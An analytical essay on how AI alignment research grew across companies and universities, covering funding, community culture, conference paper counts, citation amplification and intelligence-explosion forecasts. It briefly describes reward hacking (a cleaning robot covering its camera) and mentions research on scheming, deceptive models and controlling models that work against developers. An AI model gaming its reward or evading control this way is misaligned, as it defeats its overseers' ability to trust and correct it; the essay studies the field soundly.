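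Some academics took up alignment early. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, described a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. If it is capable enough and values nothing else, it might use people and everything they need as raw material. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley.

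By then, people with the same worry had already started companies. Émile Torres, who worked on AI safety before becoming a critic of the movement behind it, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg belonged to futurist circles long before they co-founded DeepMind. According to Torres, they founded it because they thought AGI would be the most important event in human history, and Google bought it in 2014 hoping to make money. Torres says much the same of OpenAI and Anthropic, and thinks almost nobody would be discussing AGI today without these futurist ideologies.

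That is one person's reading of other people's motives, but that person is a critic of the companies and thinks the belief came before the business. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, also note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding all three firms. If so, the companies can't have invented the concern to suit their commercial interests, though they may well have spread it for that reason later.

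The paper that did most to turn the worry into ordinary machine learning came from companies and universities together. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had six authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and it set out five problems that a research group could work on with existing systems. A cleaning robot illustrates them:

1. **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
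2. **Reward hacking:** it gets credit for seeing no mess, so it covers its camera.
3. **Scalable oversight:** its owner can't check every surface it has cleaned.
4. **Safe exploration:** it experiments with a wet mop and puts it in an electrical socket.
5. **Distributional shift:** it learned in an office and behaves badly in a factory.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects several of these problems to the older arguments, for example side effects to Bostrom's paperclip machine. But a robotics researcher who has never heard of Bostrom also has good reason to stop a robot from breaking vases, which made the agenda much easier for academics to adopt.

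### A safety technique becomes a product

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgements, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their first experiments used video games and simulated robots, but the method can also be used with language models.

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
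2. Researchers train a second model to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the scores are supposed to satisfy

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

3. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores.

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. This helps with alignment because nobody has to write down a rule for what makes an answer good, the step where the paperclip machine's designers went wrong.

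The method also made products better. Delaney and colleagues point out that it began as a safety technique but makes models more likely to respond helpfully. OpenAI used it to train language models to follow instructions, and by 2022 Anthropic was replacing some of the human judgements with AI feedback based on written principles.

Ideas moved in both directions between universities and companies. Reinforcement learning came from universities, as Transformer notes, and companies adapted it to language models. University researchers then took up the companies' version because the leading chatbots depended on it, and they also adopted its vocabulary. A professor who trains a model to write summaries that lawyers prefer can now call this work "alignment" without having any view about AI systems that resist their developers' control.

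### Donors and the return to universities

As late as 2021, AI safety, including alignment, had little standing in universities. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes AI safety as a young community with no conference of its own, although NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI regularly hosted workshops on it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe".

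Much of the money came from people connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with available resources. It began mainly with causes such as malaria nets, but some members came to believe that preventing human extinction was even more important. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, put a large sum into these causes through the FTX Future Fund. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that some of it paid for computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching. She said they regarded it as a grant like any other and did not look into the ideology behind it.

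The fund closed within a year, when FTX went bankrupt. According to Transformer, the best-known remaining donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individuals working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which has criticised the field. Transformer says federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the area depend on donors who are worried about AI.

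Students now want to work on alignment. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in the field, rose about 20-fold in three years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. This change came after the release of ChatGPT, more donor money and more company jobs, so we can't tell from the timing alone which mattered most.

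Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal calculations do, is an example of how a research priority can reach universities from several sources. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained in 2024 why academics who study language had joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

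### The community that Ahmed and colleagues studied

Ahmed was a graduate student at Berkeley when she noticed a close-knit group at AI events who shared these concerns. She told Hendrix that Bankman-Fried's money made her want to study how the group's ideas spread. She and four colleagues, whom Princeton CITP lists as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, published the study in 2024 as *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*.

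*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that several overlapping groups have become a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues describe the study as an ethnography, meaning that they observed how the community works and interpreted what they saw. They examine four activities that hold it together.

1. **Online communities and career advice.** People meet on forums such as LessWrong and get advice on which jobs would do the most good. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes how LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and users vote posts up or down. To join the more selective Alignment Forum, a person needs the trust of existing members, and Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally is not enough.
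2. **Forecasting.** Members put dates and probabilities on advanced AI and its dangers, and short timelines can help to recruit newcomers.
3. **Research papers.** Members often share these on forums and preprint servers, where other members read them first.
4. **Prize competitions.** A sponsor names a question and pays for the best answers. People without a university post can take part, but the sponsor chooses the question.

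Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on a forum. She brings ideas into the company that she learned elsewhere, and other members take the same ideas into universities and policy organisations.

The study is good evidence about how the community recruits and keeps people. It can't show how unusual the community is, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine comparable groups in depth, including the AI ethics researchers with whom the community often argues. Other fields also have prizes, mailing lists and mentors. The study also doesn't establish what alignment researchers would have worked on without the donors. *Epistemic Norms* adds that Ahmed and colleagues note the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation but propose no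 minimum standards for its research. *Epistemic Norms* suggests some, such as requiring researchers to share their materials and explain how others can verify a claim.

### Speed against scrutiny

Safety researchers give practical reasons for not publishing in academic venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, said that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Some overworked reviewers also leave the reviewing to ChatGPT. Krueger reported in 2023 that researchers outside academia had given him less flattering reasons too, such as not knowing how to write a machine learning paper.

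In *aog's Shortform*, a forum post, aog defends closeness, arguing that close-knit "scenes" make new ideas more likely because members can develop a thought that would seem strange to outsiders. Alignment research supports this argument, since most professors considered the field fringe and it had few other places to develop. Transformer grants that a small group that worked almost alone for nearly a decade would naturally be close.

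Transformer mainly criticizes the field for being too far from academia. Researchers and funders live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, and some come to mistake agreement for truth. The magazine quotes a paper comparing research on AI "scheming" with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists hoping to find language in chimpanzees over-interpreted the animals' behavior. Natural language processing (NLP) researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with NLP conferences.

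Both sides are partly right, but about different stages of research. A small group can be good at coming up with ideas but bad at finding out whether they are wrong. Researchers can publish quickly on a forum and still send the same paper to a conference afterwards, which answers the objection about speed except for those who expect AGI before peer review is finished.

Transformer reports that DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over what staff could publish from about 2022. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who mostly commented on how a paper would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. This is one person's account, but it fits the restrictions Google's researchers described in 2020.

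### Counting safety papers at conferences

If alignment had taken over academic AI research, alignment papers should be common at the main conferences. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers published at twelve venues between 2020 and 2025 for work on safety and ethics. They use "safety" for technical research on keeping advanced AI reliable and under control, and "ethics" for work on matters such as bias, privacy, accountability and social harm.

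They first searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, taken from surveys of each field and shown to two graduate researchers. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to classify whether safety or ethics was the main topic of each matching paper, based on its title and abstract. The last column of the table below shows the share of papers that passed both steps.

| Venues | All papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by the language model | Share kept |
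|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language conferences | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 4.1% |
| NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI | 48,122 | 4,054 | 2,825 | 5.9% |
| Three specialist conferences on ethics, fairness and security | 1,603 | 1,518 | 1,461 | 91.1% |

(Roytburg and Miller give 11,831 keyword matches in total, which is 85 more than their own rows add up to.)

Of the 6,442 papers kept, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. The safety-only papers made up 2.8% of all the papers collected, and the ethics-only papers 2.9%. Company employees wrote or co-wrote some of the papers, so these are shares of conference research and only rough estimates for academic research.

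Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers, and the keywords caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers. Those safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords, so the true rates are probably lower. The keywords also wrongly flagged 41% of papers for safety and 56% for ethics, which is why the second filter was necessary. These error rates are hard to reconcile with the main results. The unrelated test papers came from NeurIPS, and if 41% of such papers contained a safety keyword, more than 6,000 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers should have passed the first filter, but only 1,970 did. Perhaps most of the errors were ethics papers that used safety words, or the final search was stricter than the test.

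The language model did better. Roytburg and Miller each checked the same 120 of its decisions, and it agreed with one researcher 91% of the time and with the other 94%. They report that their agreement with each other had a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.925. But they also say they agreed on 111 of the 120 examples, which is exactly 0.925, so the reported figure is probably the uncorrected rate.

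The boundary between safety and ethics is also unclear. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are safety keywords, while "transparency" is an ethics keyword. A paper on explaining a loan decision to a bank's customer could count as either, depending on which word it used. "Out-of-distribution" is also a safety keyword, and the instructions to the language model list robustness as a safety topic, so a paper on recognising road signs in fog could count as safety. Including papers like these makes the 2.8% too high as a measure of concern about AGI.

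Other choices make it too low. The instructions exclude papers about a dataset that makes no new contribution to safety or ethics, which might remove some tests of dangerous behaviour. A paper on preference training that never uses words like "human feedback" may not match at all. The collection also omits preprints, company reports, and the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML. But these errors would have to be very large to change the picture. If the keywords missed 9% of safety papers and everything else were right, the corrected share would be

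2.8% / 0.91 ≈ 3.1%.

The number of safety and ethics papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Roytburg and Miller don't report how many papers the conferences published each year, so part of this increase may reflect the growth of the conferences. They have since released their code and filtered data, which would let others calculate safety and ethics papers' share of the total each year.

### How separate are safety and ethics?

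People who work on AI ethics often say that worrying about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They also describe a complaint in the other direction, that ethics researchers ask for things like justice without saying what an engineer should change. Safety and ethics produce almost the same number of papers at these conferences, so safety has not crowded out ethics there.

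Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that the two groups rarely work together. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. They also found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their own field. These three numbers fit together only if the calculation omits everybody who had worked on both. For every collaboration between the fields, there would be 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, and

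(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831.

The omitted authors, who had a mixed record, make up 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in this network (51%). One ethics keyword among ten safety papers is enough to count as mixed, but it is still odd to describe a field as split in two when half of its regular authors belong to neither side. The remaining authors do collaborate within their own field more often than they would if they chose co-authors at random, which would put only about 50% of collaborations within one field.

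The other measures of distance are even weaker. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within the same distance, so by that measure ethics researchers are further from one another than from safety researchers.

Co-authorship can't show whether people who work apart are hostile to each other or just working on different things. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes radical confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging". The first three could all produce the same pattern of co-authorship. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that the two camps are partly caricatures. How much ethics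 and safety research overlap also depends on how safety is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the simple view that any research intended to reduce harm from AI is safety research, which would include most ethics research, but finds that this view conflicts with how many people in the field talk.

### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compare generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. A keyword search and then an OpenAI model picked out 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability", and the model sorted each into one of eight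 categories.

Strauss and colleagues count papers by fractional authorship. If a paper has two authors from OpenAI, one from Stanford and one from Toronto, OpenAI gets half a paper and Stanford a quarter. The remaining quarter isn't counted, because Toronto isn't in the study. Each author gets only one affiliation, and the stated rule doesn't specify how to assign someone who lists both Berkeley and Google DeepMind.

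On this basis, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', although the adjusted counts (255 of 1,527 and 438 of 3,578) put the companies nearer 17%. Counting whole papers instead gives about 18% (383 of 2,157) and 13% (795 of 6,104), so the method of sharing credit has little effect on the gap. The universities published more safety papers in total, but the companies devoted a larger share of their output to the subject. If companies influence universities by making them copy company priorities, that influence had not closed the gap by early 2025.

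These shares are much higher than Roytburg and Miller's, partly because Strauss and colleagues counted only research on generative AI. They also defined safety much more broadly, including privacy, bias and policy. The six leading American universities they studied may differ from the thousands of others.

Companies and universities differed more in their topics than in their totals. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias was far more prominent in universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched for eight risky uses and problems, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They call this severe neglect by the companies, although the universities' share was only slightly higher. Companies did proportionally more work on hallucinations and factual errors,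 with 24 papers against 28 from a much larger university total, possibly because chatbots that invent facts are bad for business.

The sample has several gaps:

- OpenAlex, the main database, contains no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues collected these from the company's website. They did the same for OpenAI but not for Meta, which therefore has only 64 papers after adjustment.
- They counted research blog posts by Anthropic and OpenAI, but not posts on university websites. Companies may look more productive as a result.
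- OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, with about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing.
- They name three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different places and give no error rate, so nobody can tell how often it put a paper in the wrong category.

These gaps affect the citation comparison most, because a few famous papers already account for much of the company average. They probably matter less for the difference in topics, which would reverse only if many company papers on bias were missing.

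### Did the idea pass from companies to universities?

Strauss and colleagues also write that a philosophy of existential risk spread through company research and "eventually academia too", by way of centres such as Russell's at Berkeley and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. This would be an important finding about capture, but they assert it in a discussion of causes without testing it, and their counts do not measure how ideas spread from one place to another.

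The dates do not fit this history well. Bostrom's institute opened at Oxford a decade before OpenAI was founded, and Russell's centre opened in 2016, a year before the company paper on human feedback. Strauss and colleagues credit Russell and Bostrom with connecting technical alignment to formal models of catastrophic risk. They also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities, though they add that researchers constantly move between the two. A narrower version of their claim is more plausible. Companies probably did not introduce the study of existential risk to universities, but they did give the field working methods and jobs, and most academics began to take part when they did.

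### Which safety work pays

Delaney and colleagues give a more specific account of how business shapes the agenda. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked for the company.

Of the papers counted, 31 were on improving human feedback, 19 on mechanistic interpretability, ten on making models robust and nine on testing for dangerous capabilities. These four approaches made up 86% of the total. Three papers were on whether models seek power, three on honesty, two on removing dangerous knowledge, two on systems that are safe by design, and one on deliberately building small examples of deceptive models. None were on risks from many AI systems interacting or on controlling a model that may be working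 against its developer.

They then considered whether each approach might help a company protect its reputation, comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback, the largest category, does at least two of these, since a chatbot trained this way is less likely to insult customers and more likely to answer their questions.

Commercial incentives do less to explain why there are as many as 19 papers on interpretability, since its benefits for a product are less obvious. One explanation is that companies don't mind publishing it. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability results are relatively harmless to share, while a paper on defending a model against attack may help the attackers. A count of publications therefore partly measures what a company is willing to reveal. Delaney and colleagues left the values of employees and founders out of the analysis because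 they could not tell how those values would affect the choice between approaches. Some staff may work on interpretability because they think it will prevent a disaster.

Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm this earlier work. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because they reused Delaney and colleagues' collection of Anthropic and OpenAI papers.

Delaney and colleagues wanted to help governments and charities avoid paying for research that companies will do anyway. They name deceptive examples, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design as areas that may progress slowly without outside money. If funders follow this advice, company priorities will influence academic research even where no company pays for it, since professors will get grants for problems that companies neglect.

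## How to test whether papers lend authority to speculative claims

A published claim can gain authority without new evidence. The neurologist Steven Greenberg documented a case in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in 2009. Many specialists believed that the protein beta-amyloid builds up in and damages the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected the papers that discussed this belief, mapped the citations between them, and checked which papers contained relevant data.

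*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of evidence on a cancer operation, quotes the three distortions he found:

- **Citation bias:** authors neglected papers that refuted or weakened the belief.
- **Amplification:** papers with no data on the question cited it approvingly, so its support appeared to grow.
- **Invention:** among other things, authors turned a hypothesis into a fact "through citation alone".

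Citations can quickly amplify a result. If ten papers cite one laboratory's result and ten more cite each of those, a reader will find 110 papers that seem to support it, but only one set of data.

Surgeons and statisticians reused Greenberg's method to study papers on operations to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. They started with 51 follow-up studies and added the papers on the same cancer that those studies cited, for a total of 72. An article questioning whether the operation works had been cited only twice.

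Selective citation doesn't always favour an industry. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found that papers reporting harm from this plastics chemical were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than papers reporting none. An author's standing also seemed to affect citation more than the quality of the evidence did. If AI papers mostly cite alarming forecasts, the reason may therefore be a general preference for alarming results rather than company influence.

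Greenberg's method doesn't transfer perfectly to AGI. A laboratory could test whether beta-amyloid damages muscle, but no experiment can yet contradict a forecast of AGI in 2030. The neglected evidence would instead be material such as surveys of sceptical researchers, published criticisms and earlier forecasts that failed. But a reader can still check where a claim came from and whether its wording became more confident as later papers repeated it.

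### A procedure for AI papers

1. **Draw a random sample.** The population could be every paper that NeurIPS, ICML and ACL accepted in one year. The sample has to include papers that never mention AGI, because otherwise nobody can say how common the claims are.
2. **Extract the claims.** Readers go through the whole paper and copy out each statement about when AGI will arrive, what future AI will do, or whether people will be able to align it. They keep the full sentence, with words like "may".
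3. **Code each claim.** It is *tested* if the paper reports an experiment on it, *derived* if the authors calculate or prove it from stated premises, *cited* if they only refer to another source, and *asserted* if they give no support. Cited and asserted claims are speculative.
4. **Trace the cited claims.** Readers open the source and find the relevant passage. If that source also relies on a citation, they continue until they reach data, a derivation or a bare assertion. They also record sources that don't contain the claim at all.
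5. **Describe each link.** They note whether the source is a reviewed paper, preprint, company report, institute report or forum post, whether the wording lost any caution, and which authors had company ties.
6. **Compare papers with and without ties,** after matching them on topic and year.

The second step is harder than it looks, because forecasts often appear in subordinate clauses. For example, "As AI approaches human-level intelligence, alignment becomes critical" assumes that AI is approaching human-level intelligence, although its main claim is about alignment.

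Readers should record the type of source separately from how well it supports the claim, because a company report can contain careful measurements and a refereed paper can contain an unsupported guess. *Micropublications* proposes a standard format for recording scientific claims that links each claim to the sources cited for it and ultimately to the underlying data and methods.

A forecast can lose its caveats as papers cite one another. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the average forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. A later author might write that researchers think AGI could arrive by 2027, which leaves out the probability and changes the definition. A third might cite the second for the claim that researchers expect AGI by 2027, which is false even though each change was small.

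Some errors of this kind occur in every field. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, reports a check of 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% of them, the cited article did not support the statement at all, and another 11.1% were open to other interpretations. A test of AGI claims therefore also needs to check an ordinary technical citation from each paper for comparison. If citations on topics such as image recognition misreport their sources just as often, the problem is carelessness and has little to do with AGI.

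It also matters how much a paper depends on the claim. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* points out that a quotation error doesn't automatically invalidate a paper, since the quotation may be a formality in an otherwise sound study. Deleting an opening sentence about AGI from a paper on faster matrix multiplication wouldn't change the result, but deleting the same sentence from a paper that recommends a law because AGI is near would remove a premise of its argument.

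Raw citation counts are a poor guide to which sources authors prefer, because older papers have had more time to collect citations. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* adjusts for this by dividing a paper's citations by the number of later papers in the network that could have cited it. The best-known paper on swimming pools and childhood asthma had 26 citations, 76% of those possible, while a later one had only 11, but 92% of those possible. Researchers could calculate the same ratio for a prominent AGI forecast and for the AAAI survey in which most researchers doubted that scaling would be enough to reach AGI.

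Finally, readers need to record whether authors endorse or dispute the source they cite. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that critics of an established myth, such as the idea that people have different "learning styles", face a bias towards citations that affirm it. Counting every citation of a forecast as support would hide whatever criticism there is.

### Tracing claims in *From AGI to ASI*

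*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses how AI might develop from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it describes as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually everything. All 14 authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and three also list a university. The report therefore can't show what academics believe, though they may well cite it.

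**The date of AGI.** Genewein and colleagues write in the introduction that AGI may come within reach "perhaps within the next decade or less". The studies cited in that sentence are attached to a different claim, that models can do more and more cognitive tasks. No source or calculation supports the date, so the correct code is *asserted*. The claim about the date is also cautiously worded. The paper defines AGI as roughly median human ability at most cognitive tasks, and mentions that it may turn out to be no more disruptive than the internet.

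A later author could still cite the sentence as a Google DeepMind forecast of AGI within ten years. The citation would drop the "perhaps" and give the date the authority of a long technical report that contains no argument for it.

**The limits of current methods.** Genewein and colleagues also write that there is "relatively broad consensus" that the present approach is insufficient for human-level AGI. They cite no source for this either, although the AAAI survey would have provided some support. Unsupported claims can favour scepticism too, and a fair count has to include them.

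**The growth of computing power.** The report estimates that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. This combines computing hardware with improvements in algorithms, since a better algorithm gets more out of the same machine. A footnote multiplies three annual factors, for better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which the authors round down to 10. The code is *derived*, and the multiplication is correct. Over ten years the growth would be 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, if all three trends continued.

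One of the inputs is doubtful by the report's own figures. The report puts the hardware trend at 1.5x per year and says algorithmic efficiency improves at about twice the rate of Moore's law, "that is 3x per year". But doubling an exponential growth rate squares the annual factor, and 1.5² is 2.25. With 2.25 in place of 3, effective compute grows 8.4-fold a year and about 1.8-billion-fold in ten years, less than a fifth of the published figure. The threefold estimate may still be right for other reasons, and Genewein and colleagues mention newer estimates as high as sixfold. The next step in tracing the claim would be to check which number appears in the studies cited for the threefold gain.

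For growth rates above tenfold, the report cites two other works. One is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which the research institute Forethought published on its own website, so the right code for the link is *institute report*. The code is not a judgment of the estimates' quality, but a reader who sees only two surnames and a year can't tell the work from a journal article.

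Genewein and colleagues also took an unusual step to keep summaries from dropping their report's caveats. They ask AI assistants that summarise the report to include its definitions of AGI and ASI and its full list of obstacles to progress.

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI and 21 co-authors, is a more direct test of how universities and companies share authority. Its authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Four of the 22 list a company as an affiliation. Thore Graepel lists only University College London here, but lists Google DeepMind as well on *From AGI to ASI*. He may have changed jobs between the two papers, but a search of the authors' recent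 papers would find this tie, which the first page doesn't show.

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less. They argue that AI systems could take over AI research and produce better AI systems, which would further expand the automated workforce. They consider this possible but uncertain. The table applies the procedure's codes to four of their claims.

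| Claim | Code | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026 | Cited | A company report that Clark co-wrote |
| AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028 | Derived | An extrapolation from METR's measurements, which the authors call tentative |
| Progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation | Derived | A growth model with estimates from past research |
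| Losing control of AI could lead, at the extreme, to human extinction | Cited | The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and a 2024 article in *Science* |

Seven of the 22 also wrote the *Science* article, and Bengio is the first author of the safety report. Experts often cite themselves, which isn't improper, but a reader who counts the three publications as separate judgements will overestimate how many people have reached the conclusion.

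The claim about a tenfold speed-up rests on an explicit model. Let A be the quality of AI software. Once AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is

(1/A) dA/dt = c·A^(λ − β).

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

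4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

This is the same kind of shrinking series that titotal criticised in the AI 2027 model, but here the rate of shrinkage comes from data, though the data are weak. The 90% intervals for r in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could be below 1 in two of them. If r were 0.73 and β stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take roughly eight years. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates may be too high because they come from years when computing power was also growing quickly. Their model also leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

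The other derived claim omits a caveat. Chan and colleagues write that the length of tasks AI systems "can complete" has doubled about every three months since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) does give a doubling time of 89 days, but for the length of tasks that a model completes half the time. A system that fails half its attempts at a project has not automated it in the ordinary sense.

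In the spring of 2026, METR estimated 16 hours or more for its longest-running model and said that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, task length would exceed four working years by mid-2028 if it doubled every three months. It would reach about 11 months if it doubled every four months, which is nearer to later readings, and about six weeks at the seven-month rate of earlier years. The prediction of "several months" would therefore still hold if the trend were somewhat slower, but only if the trend continues for tasks about a hundred times longer than any that METR can measure well.

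The abstract is worded more strongly than the body. It says that AI systems are "on track" to automate most AI research within a few years, while the body uses the phrase "tentative extrapolations" for the mid-2028 date and says that full automation "should be taken seriously". GovAI's summary is more careful than the abstract because it attributes the possibility of full automation to "some experts". People who cite the paper after reading only its abstract would repeat the strongest version of the claim.

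Anthropic's best-known figure in the paper has also been repeated several times. In September 2026 the company reported that AI completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level human supervision, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. Chan and colleagues repeated the figure, as did GovAI in the summary and InfoCom in a Greek news report, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). All three attribute it to Anthropic, but where they give the number they don't mention who did the rating. Four publications now report the same single measurement, which is amplification in Greenberg's sense.

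### Warning or borrowed authority

The press mostly presented the paper as a warning from famous people. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) wrote for Axios that "AI pioneers" were warning of an explosion. The Romanian site HotNews.ro led its report, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, with two "godfathers of AI", though it mentioned that the third, Yann LeCun, had not taken part. Hinton's Nobel Prize recognised his work on neural networks and doesn't make him a proven forecaster.

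The recommendations support reading the paper as a sincere warning. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider placing auditors inside the leading companies, limiting how fast capabilities may grow, and gaining the ability to pause particular research runs. Those measures would restrict several authors' employers. According to InfoCom, Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures don't commit their companies to anything.

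Critics can reply that the paper lends academic standing to the companies' own account of their progress. Much of its evidence on automation inside laboratories comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper acknowledges this problem and recommends mandatory reporting to solve it. Until such reporting exists, its conclusion partly depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies has checked.

A long list of eminent names also doesn't show how many experts disagree. In July 2025 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on automating AI research. Its report describes a split between observers who think full automation is on the way and those who see AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

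Both readings can be partly right, since sincere authors can still lend authority to weak evidence. To measure how much the names matter, researchers could give the same summary to several hundred policy advisers, include the authors' names for a randomly chosen half, and ask all of them how likely they think an intelligence explosion is. A second random split could determine whether the summary mentions the uncertainty about r. If including the names changed the answers more than mentioning the uncertainty did, readers would be relying mainly on authority.

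### Why simple counts mislead

The Atlantic reported in December 2025 that only two of 5,630 paper titles at that year's NeurIPS conference named AGI. This is good evidence that few authors present AGI as their subject, but weak evidence of how many make speculative claims, because authors use the title for their method or result and put remarks about the future in the introduction. If 2% of those papers contained such a remark, the title count would miss more than 100 of them.

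A title search would also wrongly include the paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, which attacks AGI as a goal, and miss the paper on an intelligence explosion, whose title doesn't contain the term.

Searching the full text with a language model solves some of these problems but creates another. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 papers (2%) contain a speculative claim, and that the model flags 90% of those papers (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 97% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

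| | Has a claim | Has no claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 294 | 474 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,506 | 9,526 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 474 papers, but only 180 of them (38%) contain a claim. Anyone who reported the raw result would say 4.7% when the truth is 2%. If the error rates are known, one can correct the share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

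= (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174 / 0.87 = 2%.

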